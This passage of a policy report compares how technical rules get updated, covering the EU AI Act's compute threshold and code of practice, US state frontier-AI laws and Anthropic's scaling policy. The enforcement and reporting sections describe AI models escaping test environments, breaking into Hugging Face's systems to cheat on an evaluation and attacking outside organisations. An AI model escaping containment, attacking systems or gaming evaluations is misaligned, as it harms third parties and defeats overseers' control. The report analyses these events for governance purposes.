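LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names two other techniques that weaken the link between computation and ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for solving problems correctly, which can add a lot of ability for relatively little computation.

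A model can also do better after training if it spends more computation on each answer. It may reason through a problem at length, or attempt it a hundred times and submit the best result. This computation, known as inference, doesn't count towards the threshold.

No other single number would solve this. A higher threshold would release outdated models from the strictest duties but miss more small, efficient models, while a lower one would catch those along with many harmless models. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises one-dimensional thresholds as a departure from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the Act. Instead of relying on compute alone, the Commission can use the same delegated act under Article 51(3) to add benchmarks and other indicators of ability. However, developers run many of the tests themselves and would have little reason to get the best performance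 out of a model if a low score meant lighter regulation.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists criteria, such as how autonomously the model can act, which tools it can use and how many businesses rely on it. A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending a "qualified alert", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* calls it. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

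The threshold determines who has to supply the evidence. If a model is above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that wants lighter treatment has to show that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for including the model. As with chemicals, poor data benefit the side that doesn't carry the burden of proof.

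### Sixteen months without a new number

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported both revising the threshold and providing a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules.

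An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though that work might have made the threshold matter less. By April, experts and governments were still asking for an update, and the Commission had not committed to one. In July, Parliament and the Council rewrote dozens of provisions of the Act but did not change Article 51. The Commission doesn't appear to have proposed a new figure since.

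More than 16 months have passed since the first report of a planned update to the AI threshold, although the formal steps after adoption take three to six months. As with the nanomaterials amendment and the rules on coloured lenses, the long wait comes before anyone publishes a draft.

The Commission can update the compute threshold without meeting a high standard of evidence. In the wording reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, Article 51(3) requires it to act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible grounds, and it doesn't require proof that a model caused harm. But "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, which faces no deadline.

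Disagreement over what the update should do is a more likely explanation. Raising the threshold would please governments that want to protect their AI companies, and it might be correct, since the original aim was to cover only the most advanced models. But if the Commission raised it without adding a capability test, it would more easily miss small, powerful models, and critics could fairly suspect that it had acted for reasons of industrial policy. Companies also plan large training runs months ahead and have a legitimate interest in knowing which rules will apply.

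### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission has moved faster with tools that don't require a vote. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on which models the rules cover. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or certain other content. They also explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties itself. The Commission can revise the guidelines at any time, but it can't use them to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and EU courts may disagree with them.

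The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, is much more detailed. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The drafters started in autumn 2024 and finished in less than ten months, but they missed the legal deadline by about ten weeks.

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, but each developer works out much of the detail itself:

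1. **Safety framework.** The developer describes how it will identify severe risks, which levels of risk it will accept, and what it will do as a model approaches them. It must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Model report.** Before releasing a model, the developer normally sends the AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules) its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.
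3. **Updates.** The developer reassesses its framework at least once a year and sends any changes to the AI Office. It revises a model report if new evidence undermines the conclusions, and for its most capable models it normally does so at least every six months.

Suppose researchers develop a better test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer can add it to its framework and use it on the next model without anyone redrafting the code. The code also refers repeatedly to the state of the art, so an old test should become inadequate once a clearly better one is available. EU medical device law relies on a similar phrase.

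The drawback is that the developer sets its own limits. The FDA and a device maker agree on pass marks before the maker uses a change plan, whereas the AI Office receives a developer's framework but doesn't have to approve it before a model goes on sale. A developer under commercial pressure could loosen a limit in its framework as easily as it could tighten one. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office, so the quality of that office's staff is very important. Outsiders may see only a summary.

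Officials can also clarify the code without reopening it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The code divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the October 2026 report turns these broad categories into a checklist. The report came 15 months after the code, which is slow for advice on a few paragraphs, but the Commission did not have to negotiate it with the signatories.

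The drafters expected a full review of the code at least every two years. The July 2026 amendments made it easier to bring a revised version into use. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, which gave it general validity across the EU. Now the Commission only assesses whether the code covers the legal duties and publishes the result, so no committee of member states has to vote. The code also has less force than before. Codes have "limited legal effect", according to the amending regulation, and following one doesn't create a presumption of compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can still write binding common rules through an implementing act.

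### Who shaped the code

*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes four working groups that collected comments on each draft. Independent experts, including Bengio, chaired the groups and wrote the text. Nearly a thousand people took part, including developers, academics, officials and representatives of civil society groups.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in April 2025 that this openness was partly for show. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much less opportunity to discuss the text. The third draft, from March 2025, moved risks such as large-scale discrimination to a list that developers did not have to consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected. The final code still requires a full assessment of only the four dangers, but developers must also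 look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The draft moved in a direction that companies favoured, which is one of the more reliable signs of regulatory capture. But there was also a good reason for the change. The Act limits these duties to risks specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Separate workshops are also hard to avoid when only a handful of companies have tested a frontier model. Publishing what was discussed in them would have made the complaint easier to judge.

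OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, but some companies thought it went too far. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta has a point about the Act, which never mentions safety frameworks or levels of acceptable risk. But a developer that doesn't sign can show in some other way that it meets its duties, and it is hard to see how anyone could manage severe risks without deciding which ones are acceptable.

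### Standards that missed their deadlines

For high-risk systems, lawmakers relied on harmonised standards to turn general duties, such as accuracy and human oversight, into requirements an engineer can test. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, while the others were still in development.

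In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the committee drafting the standards came from companies or consultancies. Much of the expertise is in industry, as with medical devices, so the figure doesn't prove that companies weakened or delayed the standards.

The Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications when standards are late, but the Commission didn't write any in time. The amending regulation lists the lack of common specifications and guidance among the reasons for postponing the duties. Hundreds of specialists had not finished the standards in two years, and the Commission may have lacked the staff to write equivalent specifications in a few months.

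The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to the code of practice instead. That is sensible while testing methods change every few months, because a standard that took three years to write would be out of date when it was published. But it also means the Commission can't adopt common specifications for these models, because it must first request standards and fail to get adequate ones.

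### A new law to move the dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Act set those dates, so the Commission couldn't change them by itself, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed an amending law. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

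The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

This law took 231 days from proposal to signature, longer than any of the four amendments that mostly postponed medical device deadlines, and companies spent most of that time unsure whether to prepare for August. It also did more than those amendments. Parliament and the Council added a ban to the Commission's proposal, covering AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Legislation can evidently make rules stricter within a year when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone will defend the product.

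The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties a few months after it confirmed that standards or other support was ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Linking deadlines to readiness would have helped with medical devices, where there were too few certifiers. For AI, it would have given companies a reason to delay the standards, which their own employees help write. Fixed dates avoid that incentive but could lead to another last-minute extension if the standards are late again.

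The delay also lets more products avoid the rules. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The medical device extensions had a similar rule.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Its main complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, is a matter of political judgement. Its point about time is harder to dispute, because the standards still have to be written even if the deadline is later.

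### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to fix problems, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), a small team to check the safety frameworks and model reports of every leading developer.

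The first test came from events before that date. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Medicines regulators would have been in a stronger position because they can search a database of reports that companies must file.

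In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

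A decision against either company would show other developers what the duty to assess risk requires during internal testing, without any change to the Act. But if the EU's courts sided with the companies, the Commission couldn't close the gap with guidelines, a new code or a delegated act, because the definition is in Article 3, which only Parliament and the Council can amend.

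## US state laws that make AI developers write and update their own safety rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that leave most of the technical rules for frontier AI to the companies that build it. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own rules. The EU's code of practice also relies on developers' own safety frameworks, but companies can refuse to sign it.

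California's SB 53 came first, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of its wording.

### The same duties in three states

All three laws cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

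AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation, lists ten topics that a framework must cover. For example, a developer has to explain how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them
- chooses safeguards and checks that they are adequate before a release
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased models from theft
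- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

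SB 53 requires a developer to set its own thresholds and safeguards, publish them in a framework and comply with it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months.

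The other two states use the same coverage test, the same ten topics and the same review interval. The table shows the main differences between SB 53, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
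| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each | Same as New York |
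| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's law, which has no such ban. This removed the only provision that would have let the state judge a model's safety by its own standard.

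### Who can change what

A developer can revise its framework whenever it likes, but the definition of a frontier model is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The details of reporting are harder to change than the framework but easier to change than the definition.

| What needs updating | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
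| Definitions, including the 10^26 threshold | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Legislature; a state AI office may recommend changes each year from 2028 | Legislature; the emergency management agency may recommend changes each year from 2029 |
| Reporting details | The emergency services office runs the reporting system and can accept equivalent federal rules; deadlines need a new law | The AI office can make regulations and consider extra reporting duties | The emergency management agency runs the reporting system and lists equivalent federal rules; deadlines need a new law |

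California has the most detailed review process. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered.

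This resembles the scheduled reviews of American air quality standards, except that the legislature doesn't have to vote on the recommendations or explain why it ignored them. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department can only report the problem. The legislature accepted in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need "additional legislation".

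State legislatures can sometimes act quickly. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois bill had been idle for more than a year when its sponsor filed the first of four Senate amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later, the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, and the governor signed it on 6 July. The process from first amendment to signature took eight weeks, which is faster than any EU procedure for changing a technical rule described so far, except in emergencies. But Illinois had two existing laws to copy, and a proposal to bring more companies under the law could meet much more resistance.

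Of the three laws, only New York's gives a regulator general rulemaking power. The state's AI office, part of its financial regulator, may adopt regulations to implement the Act and may "consider" further duties to report or publish information, such as making developers send it their frameworks. Because "consider" is weaker than "impose", a developer might challenge an ambitious regulation. The office can't change the compute threshold, and the clause on extra duties covers information but doesn't mention safeguards. However, New York requires frameworks to describe the ten topics "in detail", a phrase missing from the other two laws. A regulation explaining how much detail is enough could make vague frameworks illegal without a new statute.

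The ability to add reporting duties could matter soon, because the statutes define a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was reported hurt. A developer might have to report a similar incident only if the model had deceived it. California would need a new law to require reports of such incidents without deception, while New York's office could try to do so by regulation.

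### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the most prominent framework change since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023.

Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the old version, Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that language. It recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause if it chooses.

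The commitment became looser, though since 2024 a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Other parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic now promises to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also kept its safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

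Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, find this largely convincing and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both concerns are reasonable. Anthropic's argument would justify loosening almost any costly safeguard, and Anthropic benefits commercially from not pausing.

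SB 53 doesn't seem to have constrained Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and handles the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework, which it published in December 2025. Even if SB 53 had covered the policy directly, Anthropic would only have needed to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It published both on the day the new version took effect.

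When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). That is a fair description of the law, which still lets a developer abandon a safety commitment as long as it does so openly.

OpenAI has also separated its legal duties from its broader policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents is convenient when several governments have slightly different requirements. It also lets a developer put its most ambitious promises in the document it doesn't present as its legal framework, where breaking them is less likely to lead to a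 fine.

### Why a state might let companies write the rules

Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The government requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. In their 2003 article "Management-Based Regulation", Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished this from two more familiar kinds of rule, those that require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, and those that require a particular result, such as emissions below a set limit.

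Coglianese and Lazer argued that having companies write their own safety rules works best when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and when the government can't easily measure the result. Food safety was one of their examples. A fish processor and a juice maker face different hazards, and an inspector can't test every product, so each company identifies the points where contamination could occur and monitors them.

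Frontier AI fits both conditions well. Each developer trains and protects its models differently, and nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Developers also run most of the tests and know much more about their unreleased models than any state agency does. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) makes this case for "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge".

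Developers can change their rules quickly. According to its public log, Anthropic (2026) issued four versions of its policy in the 91 days from 24 February to 26 May. One clarified how to measure whether AI was doubling the pace of AI progress, and another revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

There is some evidence that making companies plan can change their behaviour. Lori Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Factories covered by these laws cut their toxic releases more than others, although the effect was clear only for about the first six years. However, those factories could save money by wasting fewer chemicals, whereas an AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may simply lose customers.

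Coglianese and Lazer recognised that a company whose interests differ from the public's may write a plan that satisfies the law on paper and changes little, so the government has to be able to judge the plan and check that the company follows it. From the late 1990s, for instance, American meat inspectors tested products for salmonella instead of relying only on companies' hazard plans. The three AI laws require no comparable government test.

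### A threshold the company can move

The main objection to these laws is that developers decide how much evidence of danger requires stronger safeguards, and can change that threshold as their models approach it.

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

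Anthropic had good reasons to replace a threshold it couldn't measure reliably. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage from its most capable future models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. But if a chemical company had raised its own exposure limit just as its tests became hard to interpret, regulators would have wanted to review the evidence. SB 53 gives California no power to reject a change like Anthropic's.

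Defenders of the laws can reply that developers must publish what they do. Publication let Williams and Freund find the changes to Anthropic's policy within weeks and explain which ones loosened it. It also lets customers, employees and legislators compare companies. However, developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and public criticism didn't restore the pledge to pause.

The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban is broad enough to cover claims in a voluntary policy as well as in the framework the laws require, so a developer gains less by keeping two documents. But statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and the ban does not stop a developer from having weak safeguards if it describes them honestly.

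Ambiguous wording makes it harder to prove that a developer broke its own rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had clarified its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model. If a court accepted that defence, developers would benefit from writing unclear rules and explaining them only when they had to be applied.

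Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office was still building an AI accountability programme in February. The largest fine for a single violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company in the "large" category, while EU fines can reach 3 per cent. A finding that a company had lied about safety would probably harm it more than the fine.

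Illinois also requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

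Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to verification. That is right, but the auditor verifies whether a developer has an adequate written process and follows it. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the developer's risk thresholds are safe, so a developer that loosened a threshold, published its reasons and followed the new version could pass. Developers also choose and pay their auditors, as medical device makers do with notified bodies, and Illinois doesn't require auditors to get state approval first.

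Audits could still improve the frameworks indirectly. An auditor can't easily check a promise to take "appropriate" precautions, so developers may have to make more precise promises. Or they may promise less, to reduce the number of commitments they could fail to meet. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic considers broader outside review impractical because there are no well-established organisations to do it. A legal requirement for annual audits creates demand for such organisations and gives them a little over a year to prepare.

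## What the cases show about speed, capture and evidence

The table compares the main procedures for changing technical rules. Most of the durations end when the new rule is adopted, so they leave out the period companies get to comply. A dagger (†) marks a duration that doesn't start at the first official record of a problem. Most of these start later, which makes the procedure look faster than it is.

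| What changes | Who decides | Legal time limit | Observed time | Who must prove what | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH restriction | Commission, after a member-state vote | About 30 months, plus the vote | 45, 60 and 69 months from first notice | Authorities: unacceptable risk | Sales continue |
| Candidate List entry | ECHA, if member states' experts agree | 105 days, excluding the dossier | New entries about twice a year† | Authorities: a serious hazard | No new duties |
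| REACH authorisation | Commission, after a member-state vote | 3 months from expert opinions to draft | 14.5 months on average for that step† | Applicant: controlled risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no alternative | Use continues if the company applied in time |
| REACH tests for nanomaterials | Commission, after a member-state vote | None for drafting | 74 months from the official review | No set test | Old tests stay |
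| Medicine warning, EU | EMA's safety committee recommends it | About 4 months for data and assessment | Median of 5 months from confirmed signal to recommendation† | Regulators: a reasonable possibility of a link | Old label stays |
| Medicine warning, US | FDA, or the company first | 90 days from the FDA's notice, without extension or appeal | 69 days in one case† | FDA: reasonable evidence of a link | Old label stays |
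| EU rules for cosmetic devices | Commission, after a member-state vote | May 2020, later May 2021 | 68 months from the law that required them | Nobody: lawmakers had already decided | Device law doesn't apply |
| AI device update under a US change plan | FDA approves the plan, then the company decides | None for each update | 130 days to add one plan, then no official review | Company: the new version meets agreed limits | Old version stays on sale |
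| AI Act compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months for objections, none for drafting | Over 16 months since a press report, unfinished† | Commission: an update is "necessary" | Old number stays |
| AI developer's safety framework, US states | The developer | Yearly review, 30 days to publish a change | Four versions of Anthropic's voluntary policy in 91 days† | Developer: publishes its reasons | Old framework still binds |
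| EU law that postpones deadlines | Parliament and the Council | None | 20 to 231 days from proposal† | No set test | The original deadline takes effect |

### Why some rules change faster

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they can show where an explanation fails.

The Commission took longer on average to draft REACH authorisations than restrictions, even though each authorisation concerns a particular application. Of the cases, these authorisations are the worst fit for the idea that a decision about one product should be quicker than one that binds a whole market. Medicine warnings don't fit it well either, because a new EU warning normally covers every product that contains the substance.

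Compulsory data explain more, because medicines regulators receive safety reports even when they are unfavourable to the company, while authorities preparing a restriction have to find much of their evidence themselves. But data alone were not enough in the Vioxx case, because the FDA had the trial results and could still only negotiate over the label.

The speed of a decision also depends on who is harmed while the authority deliberates. Parliament and the Council postponed the medical device deadlines within months, although they are supposed to be the slow route. Hospitals would have lost devices without a postponement, so companies, doctors and governments all wanted a decision by the same date. Under REACH, by contrast, companies usually keep selling during the procedure. Medicine warnings do not fit this explanation well, because sales also continue under the old label while a change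 is considered, and the process is still fairly quick.

Officials may move faster when they can undo a mistake. They can remove a warning if later data clear the medicine, whereas a company that has closed a production line may never reopen it. The clearest counterexample is the AI Act's compute threshold. It should be one of the easiest rules to update, because the Commission could replace the number again a year later, but the Commission has not moved quickly.

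Finally, missing some deadlines has consequences. When the FDA's talks with a company run out, the agency can order the new label, so stalling gains the company only weeks. When the Commission overruns its three months for drafting a restriction, the old rule stays in force. ECHA's expert committees are an exception, because they face no obvious penalty for lateness but still came much closer than the Commission to meeting their time limits on the Roadmap files. Like EMA's safety committee, they have standing members, scheduled meetings and a defined question to answer. The Commission's drafts, by contrast, have to satisfy many departments with different aims.

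The best explanation combines the default with the deadline. Rules change quickly when delay hurts someone who can end it. But most of the fast changes are also mild. Apart from temporary emergency measures, no case combines a fast procedure with a severe restriction on a product that companies were determined to defend. A chemical ban run on the medicines timetable might slow down simply because companies would fight it.

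### Proving capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because it can keep competitors out. His examples included occupational licences and weight limits for trucks. The FDA's rules for lung-scan software can also be read less favourably, because they require more of newcomers than of the first entrant, Imvaria, as Stigler's theory would predict.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They would require three things before calling a rule captured:

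1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They also distinguish Stigler's kind of capture from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules instead of acquiring them. Most of the complaints in these cases are about corrosive capture.

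None of the cases clearly passes the whole test. The Commission narrowed the PFHxA restriction after its experts had supported a broader one, but nobody has shown that lobbying was the reason. The EU's code of practice for AI moved toward the companies' position, but what they told the drafters in their separate workshops has not been published. Vioxx comes closest, because Merck negotiated over the wording and the heart data appeared late and in a less prominent place, but it is unclear how much of the delay Merck caused. Carpenter and Moss would also call this weak capture, because patients were still better off with the FDA than without it.

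Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture. That is reasonable for a scholar who wants to avoid false accusations, but someone designing a procedure can't wait for such proof and has to look at the opportunities for influence instead.

### Too much information, and who supplies it

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that interest groups can gain control of American rulemaking without secrecy, by overwhelming an agency with letters, studies and comments. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter this material, and participants are safer submitting too much than too little. Groups that lack the resources to keep up drop out.

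Wagner also co-wrote the study of 90 toxic-emission rules that Pierce used in the ossification dispute. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the EPA had an average of 178 contacts with outsiders per rule before it published a proposal, more than twice the number of comments it received afterwards. It had 170 times as many contacts with industry as with public interest groups. Much of this contact was surely necessary, since factory operators know their own emissions best, but most of the discussion took place before the public had a text to comment on.

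How easily regulators can use evidence depends on its format and timing as well as its volume. EMA can use its huge database of side-effect reports because the reports follow a standard format. The thousands of comments on the PFAS proposal were probably harder to handle, since many were arguments for a particular use with its own costs and alternatives. Hermann and colleagues complain that chemical companies supply too little information early on and too much too late. A standard format and a firm deadline would help with both problems.

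In recent counts, the European Commission met business far more often than civil society. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) summarises an April 2026 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. In 2025, 84 per cent of the relevant Commissioners' meetings were with business and 7.8 per cent with civil society. The report also examined 22 "reality checks", closed sessions in which the Commission asks people who apply a law how it works in practice. On average, 79 per cent of participants came from business, and eight sessions included nobody from civil society.

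The Commission says reality checks collect facts from "practitioners in companies", so the usual transparency rules for meetings with lobbyists don't apply. This is fair if the Commission is asking how long a form takes to fill in, but less so if it uses the session to help decide which duties to remove. In July 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the exemption. Anjinho (2026), in *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*, asked how the Commission distinguishes a request for expertise from a consultation on policy.

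A better objection to the 84 per cent figure is that Brussels has many more business lobbyists than campaigners, so business would hold most of the meetings even if every organisation had the same chance of getting one. *Who Gets Heard in EU Environmental Policymaking?* (Giufrè, 2026) presents research from Maastricht University that avoids this problem, covering more than 8,500 organisations and their meetings with the Commission's environment and climate departments. In the first year of both the current Commission and the previous one, more than a quarter of business groups had access, compared with 17 per cent of environmental NGOs. The gap is real but much smaller than in the raw counts, at least in the two departments most likely to listen to environmentalists.

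Meeting counts also don't show differences within industry. *Analysis shows ongoing lobbying efforts from chemicals industry against REACH revision* (Food Packaging Forum, 2026) reports that, of the 93 industry meetings in Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier count for REACH, five appeared to be in support of a more ambitious reform. The article gives the number of NGO meetings as 14 in one place and 19 in another.

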